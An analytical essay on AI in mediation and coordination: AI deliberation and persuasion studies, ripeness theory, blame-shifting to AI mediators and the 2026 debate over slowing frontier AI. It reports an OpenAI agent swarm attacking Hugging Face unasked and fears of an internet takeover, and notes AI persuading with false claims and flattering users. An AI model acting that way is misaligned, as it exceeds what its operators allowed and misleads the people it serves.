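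Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. A language model uses the opinions to draft many statements, each meant to express what the group has in common. A second model predicts, from what each person wrote, how that person would rank the statements. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the group the top-ranked statements. The members write critiques of the winning statement, which the system uses to draft and rank a new set, and the members vote on the revised statements. Tessler and colleagues trained both models on earlier groups' opinions and ratings, so the system learned what kinds of statement people tend to endorse.

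Predicting votes instead of collecting them lets the system consider far more drafts than anyone would want to read, but a mistake about one person can decide what the whole group sees. Suppose the system predicts that three of five members slightly prefer draft X and the other two strongly prefer draft Y. X wins a simple vote, because rankings do not record how strongly people feel. If one of the three actually prefers Y, the group should have seen Y.

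More than 5,000 people in the UK discussed subjects such as Brexit, immigration and childcare in the Habermas Machine experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided after the process, but people who had only read one another's opinions were not. According to a passage quoted in *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), the revised statements also gave dissenters a prominent place instead of just expressing the majority's view.

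The preference for the AI over the human mediators was modest, at 56% to 44%, and the study compared them on writing. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human and relational side of deliberation. Group members never had to face one another, and a mediator who has earned two enemies' trust may get them to say things they would not write in a text box. Tessler and colleagues warn that participants must be representative and willing to take part in good faith. Their system does not check facts, so a group can agree on a statement that rests on an error. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, researchers had done relatively little to test how well such tools work.

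People can also endorse a statement because it leaves out what divides them. Almost everyone could accept that immigration should be "fair and well managed", but a government still has to decide how many people to admit. In a peace negotiation, the omitted issue may be the whole dispute. Group voting also suits citizens of one country better than two states, because three people from A could outvote two from B. A version of the method for adversaries would need a statement that each side endorsed separately, and such a statement may not exist.

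### Persuading people in any direction

In the conspiracy experiments, the researchers chose the side that the evidence supported. AI can also change minds on political questions that evidence alone does not settle. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, preprint June 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued in favour, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

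| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (percentage points) | The AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had disagreed with a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but it did not significantly improve their results.

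Speed seems to explain most of the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the coached debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. Across people and machines, the average number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well.

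This result fits the conspiracy experiments, where evidence also persuaded people, but it weakens the hope that true claims persuade better than false ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of mind, and that participants could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims. In the 2024 conspiracy study, a fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. The AI may have succeeded because its claims were specific and plentiful, and true ones happened to be available. Earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

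A government that did not want a settlement could therefore use the same method to harden its public against one. Its AI could tell each voter about real or invented violations of past ceasefires and answer every doubt within a second. Supporters of a treaty could do the same, but the two campaigns would cancel out only if they reached similar people equally often. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that AI companies could tilt such a contest by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. A company that let its AI argue for a treaty but not against it would be taking a side in another country's politics, even if it meant well.

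Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Belief in conspiracy theories had stayed lower for two months, but the experiments covered different subjects and followed up after different delays, so they do not show that factual beliefs change more permanently than political attitudes.

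This makes timing important for a peace deal. If a campaign reached one voter in ten just before a referendum and moved each by 12.9 points, average agreement would rise by about 1.3 points. Ten months later, only about 0.2 points of that rise would remain. Average agreement doesn't translate directly into vote share, but a temporary shift could settle a result as close as Colombia's. The deal would then have to survive for years while public support drifted back towards where it began.

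### From changing a belief to accepting a concession

A person can believe something much less strongly and still make the same choice. Suppose a treaty is worth 60 units to a voter if the other side keeps it and 10 if the other side cheats, and having no treaty is worth 35. She should vote yes if she thinks the chance of cheating is below 50%. If a conversation lowers her estimate from 80% to 67%, the treaty is worth 26.5 and she still votes no. The same 13-point drop would change the vote of someone who began at 60%. In the experiments, too, most believers who became less confident stayed on the same side of the scale.

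She may also be right to expect cheating. If she is, an adviser that made her more trusting by overwhelming her with claims would have harmed her, even if she later approved of the treaty. And if she refuses because she regards the land as sacred, the conversation has addressed a belief that doesn't affect her decision.

The participants had little at stake. They were paid for their time, mostly recruited online, and gave their ratings in private. A politician who changes her mind about an enemy has to do so in front of colleagues and voters who remember what she said before. Only one experiment here asked people to give something up. Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete with professional fundraisers to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers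 by about 7 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the sacrifice is tiny and helps children instead of an adversary. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

None of these experiments recruited ministers, generals or negotiators. Such people might be harder to persuade, because they have staff to check the AI's claims and positions to defend, or they might listen more carefully, because their mistakes would have worse consequences. The reason the AI persuaded ordinary people is probably the best guide to how they would respond. It succeeded largely because it knew far more about the subject than the participants did. A minister who has spent ten years on a border dispute, and reads intelligence reports the AI has never seen, may know more than it does about the points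 her decision depends on. If her government gave the AI those reports, it might regain its advantage, but she would still have to want to talk to it.

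## Can an AI mediator help when leaders are not ready or fear the blame?

A leader can find her enemy's terms tolerable and still refuse to negotiate. If she expects to win the conflict soon, diplomats usually wait until she no longer does. If she fears that voters will punish whoever signs, diplomats look for someone else who can appear to have made the decision. An AI mediator might shorten the wait or take some of the blame, but so far researchers have tested AI mediators mainly in disputes where little was at stake.

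### When is a conflict ripe?

Warring parties often accept proposals that they have known about for years, so something other than the terms must have changed. In *Ripeness*, Zartman (2000) argues that serious talks begin only when both sides perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. In a mutually hurting stalemate, both sides find the deadlock painful and believe they cannot win by escalating. They perceive a way out when they sense that negotiation could produce a solution and that the enemy is also willing to look for one. They need not know what the solution is, or suffer equally or for the same reasons.

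An earlier version of the theory also required each side to have a spokesman who could make commitments for it. Zartman dropped this from the definition because it concerns how a party is organized, not what it perceives, but he still thinks productive talks need such leaders. He calls ripeness necessary but not sufficient, since the parties or a mediator still have to act on it. Parties sometimes negotiate without being ready, for example to rest and rearm.

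In El Salvador, the government and the FMLN, a coalition of left-wing guerrillas, fought a civil war from about 1980. Talks in 1984, 1987 and the autumn of 1989 failed. In November 1989 the FMLN launched its largest offensive and entered the main cities, including the capital. The offensive did not overthrow the government or start the popular uprising the FMLN had hoped for, but it showed wealthy Salvadorans that the army could not protect them. Alvaro de Soto, the United Nations mediator, wrote that both sides began to see that they could not win and that the war "was causing pain that could no longer be endured".

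Both sides then turned to the UN, which helped them negotiate an end to the war. President Alfredo Cristiani could speak for much of the Salvadoran right, and the FMLN's commanders could speak for its fighters. They signed a peace agreement in January 1992. Under it, the FMLN disarmed and became a political party, while the government cut the army and created a civilian police force.

The stalemate was probably not the only reason for peace, though de Soto saw the offensive as the turning point. Soldiers murdered six Jesuit priests during the offensive, and the US Congress later withheld half of its military aid to El Salvador. The FMLN's Nicaraguan allies also lost an election in February 1990.

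### Can anyone recognize ripeness in advance?

Several scholars have objected that the theory is circular. If observers call a conflict ripe because the talks succeeded, ripeness cannot explain the success. Zartman replies that ripeness is a perception, which exists whether or not anyone acts on it. Researchers can look for it in leaders' statements about pain and deadlock, and compare these with casualties and costs. In his theory, whether leaders are in a stalemate depends on whether they believe they are, however weak or strong the evidence. But he concedes that the theory cannot predict when their perception will change.

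This answers the charge of circularity, but the mediator still has a difficult judgement to make, because leaders who are in pain have good reason to hide it. In June 1991 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited Belgrade and concluded that Yugoslavia's leaders did not feel enough danger to negotiate seriously. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the war in Bosnia, called this a crucial misreading. Chester Crocker, who spent years mediating over Angola and Namibia, thought timing was "a matter of feel and instinct".

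Most statistical tests of the theory are indirect. *Pain, pressure and political cover* (Beardsley, 2010) studied international crises since the First World War and found that mediation was more likely when a conflict was more costly. This fits the theory, but the parties to a costly conflict may not see it as a stalemate, and they may accept a mediator without making peace.

Moorad Mooradian and Daniel Druckman came closer to a direct test in *Hurting Stalemate or Mediation?* (1999). Using a record of events in the war between Armenians and Azerbaijanis over Nagorno-Karabakh, they compared six mediation attempts with the heavy fighting of 1993 and early 1994. The two sides moved towards negotiation after the fighting, but not after the mediation attempts. This is only one war, and the two sides signed a ceasefire, not a settlement. Azerbaijan later built a stronger army and retook the region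 in 2020 and 2023. Zartman had already cited the ceasefire as an unstable result. He argues that pain can start talks, but that a lasting settlement also needs a future that attracts both sides, which he calls a mutually enticing opportunity.

AI could allow better tests by reading thousands of speeches and interviews and rating how trapped each leader sounded before talks began. However, a language model has learned from its training data that El Salvador made peace in 1992, so hindsight could affect its rating of a speech from 1989. A fairer test would be to rate leaders in current wars, publish the ratings and wait to see which leaders make peace.

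Mediators would also need to know how many people on each side are ready. GSDRC, a research service, summarises a variant called readiness theory, which measures ripeness by how broad a coalition across both sides wants to end the conflict and is optimistic about talks. An AI could estimate this by privately interviewing hundreds of officers and officials, if they trusted it not to report them for disloyalty. A tool like the Habermas Machine might then help them draft a common position.

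### Could a forecast replace the pain?

People die while mediators wait for a stalemate, and some mediators have helped to create one. Zartman gives the example of NATO's bombing of Serb positions in Bosnia in 1995, and admits that his theory implies a mediator may have to let a conflict get worse before it can get better. If leaders could see a stalemate coming, they might not have to live through it. White and black leaders in South Africa began negotiating in 1990 largely because they feared a future catastrophe, not because of the casualties at the time.

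Suppose a president can settle now for an outcome she values at 50, or fight for another year and suffer losses she values at 24. Victory would be worth 100 to her, and without it she could still settle for 50 at the end of the year. If she believes her chance of victory is 60%, fighting on is worth 56 after subtracting the losses, so she fights. If a forecasting system convinced her that the chance was only 20%, fighting on would be worth 36 and she would settle. Settling is the better choice for her whenever the chance is below 48%. The FMLN's leaders had begun to doubt their prospects in 1988, so a credible forecast might have persuaded them to settle before the offensive.

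The forecast also has to discourage the enemy, and an accurate forecast will discourage both sides only if they are in a mutual stalemate. If the president's chance is 20% because the enemy is about to break through, the same analysis will encourage the enemy to keep fighting or demand much better terms. The two sides might still settle on those terms, but an enemy that expects a collapse may prefer to wait for it.

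A mediator also needs its own source of information. If it only repeats what one side has told it, the other side will trust the message no more than if it had come directly from that side. In records of attempts to manage disputes between 1937 and 1985, passing on information made no difference when the mediator had no independent source, which fits this reasoning. An AI that analysed satellite images, prices and casualty records might have such a source, though intelligence services would still ask who had built it and who could alter it.

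AI could also keep wars going. A general who asks an AI for a way to win will probably get one, especially if the system tends to agree with him. Better targeting or cheaper drones could persuade an army that the deadlock is about to end. Zartman notes that a ripe moment passes when a party regains hope of winning by escalation, and an arms race in AI could renew that hope every few months. Both sides may be wrong to hope, even though each would have a forecast that supports it.

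Some parties respond to pain by fighting harder. Zartman describes how the United States expected pressure to persuade Iran to release the American hostages it held from 1979 to 1981, while Iran saw the pressure as proof that the Americans had not repented. Showing such a party that the coming year will be terrible may strengthen its belief that its sacrifice is noble. It may respond better if the other side admits it did wrong, as people with sacred values sometimes do. Leaders who personally profit from a conflict may not be hurt by the stalemate at all.

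A mediator still has work to do before leaders are ready to negotiate. Crocker advised mediators to stay available, keep a channel open and offer flexible ideas during this period. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, a handbook by Zartman and de Soto, advises mediators to assess whether a stalemate exists and how the parties see it. AI could do much of this monitoring and drafting at little cost, even in wars that the UN considers too unpromising for its limited staff.

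An AI mediator that anyone could summon at any hour would, however, make stalling easier. A government could answer every demand for peace by pointing to its AI-mediated talks. Beardsley (2006), in *Politics by Means Other than War*, found that parties tend to accept mediation when their dispute is already manageable, or when they have devious reasons, such as playing for time. The manageable cases make mediators look more effective than they are. Egypt and Israel, for example, had fought five wars and President Sadat had already visited Jerusalem by the time President Carter brought the two countries to Camp David in 1978.

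### Cover for an unpopular concession

A leader who no longer expects to win may still fear being blamed for giving up land. She gains protection from blame, or political cover, when a concession appears to come from a third party. Beardsley writes that a mediator can provide this cover by obscuring who is responsible for a disappointing outcome or by signalling that the compromise was prudent.

Suppose a border deal would win a president 6 points of support from voters who are tired of the dispute and lose her 10 points from voters who blame her for the deal. She would refuse, because she would end up 4 points down. If a court ordered the same border and that cut the loss from blame to 5 points, she would gain 1 point by complying.

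Leaders seem to use courts this way. Allee and Huth's *Legitimizing Dispute Settlement* (2006) analysed nearly 1,500 rounds of talks about disputed territory. Leaders were more likely to choose a legal ruling when they were highly accountable to a domestic opposition and when the public cared a great deal about the dispute. A negotiated concession would be hardest to get approved at home under these conditions. In 1986, for example, Israel and Egypt sent their dispute over Taba, a small strip of beach on the Red Sea, to arbitration after Israel's coalition had quarrelled over it. The arbitrators ruled mostly for Egypt in 1988, and Israel handed Taba over the following year.

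Still, few leaders take this route. According to *Land Feuds and Their Solutions* (2006), only 30 of the 1,490 rounds in Allee and Huth's data, about 2%, led to a court or an arbitrator. The data covers 348 disputes between 1919 and 1995. Allee and Huth's result therefore rests on a small number of rulings, and most leaders apparently preferred to keep control of the outcome rather than be protected from blame.

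Some evidence also suggests that a ruling changes what voters think. In an online experiment, 494 Indians considered a fictitious case in which India gave China or Pakistan two of three disputed islands. They were more willing to support the concession if an international court had ordered it, and the ruling also affected which division they thought was fair. But it did not reduce their fear that the neighbour would make further demands.

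Mediators can give leaders cover from blame without issuing a binding ruling. Beardsley found that mediation was more likely when leaders risked punishment at home for seeking peace, and when they were more inclined to concede. Leaders seemed to need less cover when the conflict was very damaging, perhaps because voters who have suffered enough will accept a concession without an excuse. So cover should be most useful before a conflict becomes a stalemate that is painful for both sides, which is also when an AI's help would save the most lives.

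A mediator can also fail completely to shield leaders from blame. In 1905 President Theodore Roosevelt mediated the end of the Russo-Japanese War, and Japan gave up its demand for a large payment from Russia. Crowds rioted in Tokyo, and Japan's government fell within months.

### Do such settlements last?

Leaders who needed a mediator to reach an agreement may also need help complying with it. *Agreement without peace* (Beardsley, 2008) studied crises from 1918 to 2001 and found that mediation helped the parties reach agreement in the short run but made the agreements less durable. Beardsley argues that mediators supply artificial incentives, such as aid or threats, which fade as the mediator loses influence and the parties' demands change. Summaries of his book *The mediation dilemma* describe concessions that the parties could not sustain.

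Researchers disagree about how strong this pattern is. Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) cite a 1999 study by Werner that found mediation had no effect on how long peace lasted after a war. Ruhe and Volg later reanalysed Beardsley's data and disputed his conclusions. In his reply, *Clarifying the mediation dilemma*, Beardsley maintained that almost all of his original findings still held. Nobody can randomly assign mediators to wars, so it is difficult to know whether mediation weakens agreements or whether mediated conflicts were harder to settle for good.

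This research covers mediation in general and does not separate agreements that gave leaders cover from the rest. Court rulings have a mixed record too. Israel accepted the loss of Taba, but Ethiopia refused for 16 years to carry out a 2002 ruling that gave the border town of Badme to Eritrea. Ethiopia had agreed in advance that the ruling would be final, but no outsider forced it to comply.

An AI mediator would have less leverage over the parties than a great power does. *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes* (Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues, 2006) compared mediators who only helped the parties communicate, mediators who also proposed terms, and mediators who used rewards or threats. Using rewards or threats did most to produce formal agreements. An AI can help with communication and propose terms, but it cannot offer aid or send military forces. It would probably secure fewer formal agreements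 than an American secretary of state, though its agreements would depend less on incentives that later disappear.

### How Congress closed military bases

Political cover also works within one country. During the 1980s the US Defense Department had more bases than it needed, but members of Congress fought to keep those in their own districts. After 1977, when Congress made closures much harder, the department closed no major base for about a decade. In 1988 Congress approved a new method, which it used again, with changes, in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005.

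The Defense Department proposed a list of military bases to close under published criteria. An independent commission then visited bases, held public hearings and changed the list. The president had to accept or reject the whole list, and if he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to stop them all. A senator could therefore protest, vote against the list and tell voters that she had done everything she could, while knowing that the closures would happen. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking that year's list, and all five lists took effect.

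The commission did more than give advice. Congress had agreed to the procedure before anyone knew which bases would close, so nobody could be sure the commission would favour them. The commission dealt with all the bases at once, which prevented members from saving them one at a time by trading votes. The procedure also made approval the default, so no member had to vote for a closure in her own district.

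Protection from blame depended on people believing the process was impartial. In 1995 President Clinton accepted the list but planned to keep many jobs at two large depots in California and Texas by handing their work to private companies. Republicans accused him of buying votes, and Congress did not allow another round of base closures for ten years. It also refused the Defense Department's requests for new rounds in the 2010s, even though every earlier list had taken effect.

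### Could an AI take the blame?

An AI could replace the commission's analysts more easily than its members. It could compare thousands of possible lists or borders and show that it had treated every district alike. But a voter who loses her job wants to know who decided, and if she is told that software did, she will ask who chose the software.

Third parties can take blame for leaders in different ways. The arbitrators in the Taba case had authority because both governments had promised to obey them and because people already accepted that courts settle legal questions. The base commissioners were named individuals who explained their choices in public and risked their reputations. A president who follows an AI's proposal has usually chosen the system and could have ignored its advice, so she can hardly say she had no choice. Two governments could give an AI similar standing by agreeing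 on it and promising in advance to follow its decision, but their leaders would have to accept the risk of losing before they got any protection from blame.

A human mediator can protect a leader from blame. If a president says privately that she could accept a border but cannot be the one to propose it, the mediator can propose it as his own idea. An AI could do the same, but the conversation might leave a complete record. If an opposition newspaper obtained the record, voters would blame the president for making the concession and for hiding her part in it. An AI with a strict rule against deception might also refuse to present her idea as its own.

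Mediators can also use blame as a threat. Siniver (2022) examines why some mediators try to save talks by threatening to publicly accuse an uncooperative party. Both sides might find it hard to dismiss an accusation from an AI they had chosen together. But they would tell the AI less once they knew it could accuse them.

Experiments suggest that delegation shifts blame. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), an experiment by the economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher, one player could choose between a fair and an unfair division of money among four people or delegate the choice to a second player. If the second player chose the unfair division, the losers mostly punished that player rather than the one who had delegated. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2022), a laboratory experiment by Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl, found that people who delegated to a machine avoided punishment more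 easily than people who delegated to another person.

An AI mediator's proposals would be closer to advice that a leader can reject. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 Americans to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When an AI had recommended the standard treatment, people held the doctor less liable if he had followed the advice than if he had rejected it. When the AI had recommended an unusual treatment, rejecting the advice did not protect him in the same way. An AI's advice can therefore affect how people judge the person who decides. But leaders, unlike doctors, can be accused of betraying their country, and voters may already distrust a politician who blames experts for her decision.

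A leader may also take the blame for the AI. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human is blamed for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. A minister who signs an AI-mediated treaty is an obvious target if the other side breaks it. If she expects this, she can't count on the AI to protect her from blame.

If an AI did absorb the blame, it could do so for any decision. A president could blame the system for a concession, but also for an air strike or for rejecting the enemy's offer. The AI company could then say that officials had written the instructions, and the officials could say that they had relied on the company. Experiments by Köbis and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025, suggest that people may act less honestly when a machine acts for them. Participants could earn more money by misreporting die rolls.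 About 95% were honest when they reported the results themselves, but fewer than one in five were honest when they could give a machine a general goal, such as earning more, and leave the reporting to it.

A commission of named people who use AI and take responsibility for its proposals would avoid much of this. It could publish the system's instructions, explain why it had accepted or changed each recommendation, and answer questions in parliament. The AI would speed up the commission's work and make its comparisons easier to check, while the members would give the proposals standing. The leaders would still have to agree on the members.

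### An AI mediator in a quarrel over a jersey

The best recent experiment on AI mediation, Hale and Gratch's *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), compared AI mediators with human beginners. In it, 164 Americans each played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. OpenAI's GPT-4o played every buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator built on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online, and the rest had none.

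Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among four issues: the refund, the two reviews and the apologies. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 for getting what they valued most, but got no bonus if either side walked away. The mediators could see both sides' priorities and speak after every message. Another model then scored the emotions in the sellers' messages just before and after each intervention.

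| | AI mediator | Novice human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| Sellers' negative emotion after an intervention | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | None |

To check whether anger faded by itself, Hale and Gratch had a model mark where it would have intervened in disputes that had no mediator. The AI's advantage in reducing negative emotion was statistically significant. But a language model scored the emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's (a correlation of 0.58).

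The evidence that the AI produced better deals is weaker. It did not significantly raise the total value of agreements across all disputes. Its advantage over human mediators appeared to grow when the two sides cared about different things and so had more to trade, but that pattern was only marginally significant for their joint points (p = 0.056). Differences in how often disputes ended without a deal could easily be due to chance. The AI suggested specific exchanges, such as returning the jersey for a refund while both sides updated their reviews, whereas the examples from the human mediators were vague appeals for compromise. These mediators were untrained, so the result does not show that an AI would outperform a professional.

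This dispute differed from a war in nearly every way that matters to a mediator. The buyer was a program that could not be humiliated, and the sellers had no army, voters or rivals. The mediator had access to both sides' priorities, whereas presidents hide theirs. The sellers learned only afterwards which of the other parties were AI systems, so the experiment does not show how people treat a mediator they know is an AI. It also did not test whether a mediator can give leaders political cover, because nobody had to defend the result to anyone else.

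The experiment showed how easily people refuse a deal when little is at stake. Both sides lost something by refusing, since a seller who got no deal lost the bonus, yet 87 of the 164 disputes ended without a deal. In one exchange with a human mediator, the seller offered a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey, and the buyer agreed. They still disagreed about an apology, and the dispute ended without a deal after the seller wrote, "I don't negotiate with customers like this".

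## Which should come first, better judgement or better coordination tools?

People who fund or build AI tools to reduce conflict must divide limited money and time between two kinds of tool. Epistemic tools help people form accurate beliefs, for example by forecasting how a war will go. Coordination tools, such as automated negotiators, help people find, make and enforce agreements. Some tools do both. An AI auditor that inspects one side's records informs the other side and makes the first side's promises easier to believe.

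### Christiano and Critch

The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch argued about this choice in 2021, in comments on Critch's article about how competition between automated companies could end in disaster. Christiano agreed that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any account of how humanity might destroy itself. But he thought people always want to cooperate in order to solve some other problem, such as making AI systems do what their users want, so funders should compare work on cooperation with direct work on that problem.

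Christiano also compared cooperation with other ways of making people more capable. Cooperating better and thinking better both help people deal with problems, but both also bring future problems sooner, because human activity causes most of them. His impression was that improving cooperation offers a better trade-off than bigger brains, but a worse one than more accurate beliefs.

Critch agreed with the ranking but warned that some beliefs are self-fulfilling. If two companies each expect the other to break a pact, both will break it. He thought it plausible that gains in accuracy that favour defection are worse than no gains, though he called this a hedge.

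They disagreed more about AI systems. Christiano expects coordination among reasonably aligned AIs to resemble coordination among humans, so he would rather help existing people and institutions cooperate than fund research on training AI systems to interact. If he is right, AI agents will face most of the difficulties human negotiators do. Critch thinks the problem is different for AI systems, or tied to extinction risk in a distinct way. He also thinks Christiano undervalues technical work that helps humans cooperate. His example was the blockchain, a shared digital record that can hold contracts that execute automatically.

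### When information is enough

Suppose two AI companies are each about to release a powerful model. Releasing it now is worth 10 to a company. Releasing it after three months of safety work is worth only 3 but carries no risk of failure. If either company's rushed model fails, each company loses 25 because regulators blame the whole industry.

| Chance that a rushed model fails | Value to each if both release now | Value to each if both wait | What each does without an agreement |
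|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 3 | Releases now |
| 20% | 0 | 3 | Releases now |
| 40% | −10 | 3 | Waits |

If the true chance is 40% but both companies believe it is 10%, they lack only information. A good evaluation would persuade each of them to wait, whatever its rival did, without a treaty or inspector.

At a 20% risk, both companies would be better off if both waited. But a company that releases while its rival waits gets 5 instead of 3, so both release and end up with 0. More evaluation will not help, because both already know the risk. Each needs a way to check that the other is waiting and to punish it if it is not. With these numbers, an agreement is useful only when the risk is between 14% and 28%. Below that range both do better by releasing, and above it each waits anyway.

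Now suppose the risk is 20%, both companies know it, and they have an inspector they trust completely. But one chief executive would give up 5 to avoid letting a rival limit what she builds. Waiting under an agreement is then worth −2 to her, which is less than the 0 she gets from racing. Neither a better forecast nor a better contract will change her decision, because she already knows the risk and trusts the inspector but is unwilling to compromise.

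The example also shows that accuracy can do harm. If both companies wrongly believe the risk is 40%, both wait and get 3. When somebody proves that it is really 20%, both release and get 0. Critch described the same result for beliefs about what other people will do. A funder could reduce the danger by making sure the companies have a workable agreement ready before the estimate comes out.

### The case for each kind of tool

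Forethought argues that better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to powerful AI, because competition will otherwise push developers to race. With better tools, the companies could choose to be cautious together. Forethought adds the condition that caution must be the right choice for the group, which somebody has to judge first. In the example, a pact to wait when the risk was only 10% would lower each company's payoff by 2.

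One argument for starting with tools that improve judgement is that a single company or ministry can adopt them alone, whereas a coordination tool is useless until at least two parties want it. Better forecasts also help a government that never reaches an agreement. But these tools help only people who want to know the answer, and they can also help an aggressor choose the best moment to attack.

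Coordination tools can also help people cooperate for bad purposes. Forethought warns that confidential tools could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and small groups plot coups. Plotters struggle to find and trust one another without anyone informing on them, which protects governments. An AI that secretly introduced people with matching aims and guaranteed their promises to one another would remove much of that protection. But if the authorities could read its records, they could use them for surveillance. Forethought also worries that people may become more selfish if automatic enforcement replaces the social habits that now reward honesty.

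Forethought still expects faster progress on some coordination tools to do more good than harm, partly because the rest of society could use them against plotters, though it says it does not yet know which designs are best. Coordination between AI companies is particularly awkward. An agreement between two rivals to release their models later protects the public but also reduces supply, and the private channel they use to reach it would also let them agree on prices.

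### The 2026 dispute over slowing AI

The companies' actual argument over slowing down began in the summer of 2026. In July, an open letter called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the most advanced AI enough for safety work to keep up. By August other AI leaders had endorsed a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test advanced models across the industry. There was still no formal agreement to slow down, as Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*

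In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

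- Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once.
- Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult.
- Democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Chinese critics called the idea a "Cold War tactic", in the words of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026).

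On 25 September the United States and China announced a dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they could not agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, President Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calling it an "AI" dialogue. The next day, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

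On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed a White House accord. Each company agreed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside evaluator and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord is voluntary and has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four measures limits the pace of development, which may be why both Zuckerberg and Amodei could sign it.

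By mid-November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. At a summit in Shenzhen that month, Trump and President Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary told CNBC. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The same week, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology.

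Amodei went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposing a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and before selling it, and the authorities could stop the training or release of models that failed safety tests. Companies would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Anthropic had already postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and was testing a 14-day version of the waiting period, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

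Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they want the leading companies to agree on these limits, whereas Amodei wants a law. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone much further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

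### Disagreements about facts

If American companies held back new AI models for an extra six months, their lead over Chinese companies might hardly change, although many opponents of a slowdown expect China to take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American companies closely. They learn from American models, copy proven methods and sometimes benefit from theft. A six-month delay would leave them with about six months' less new material to learn from.

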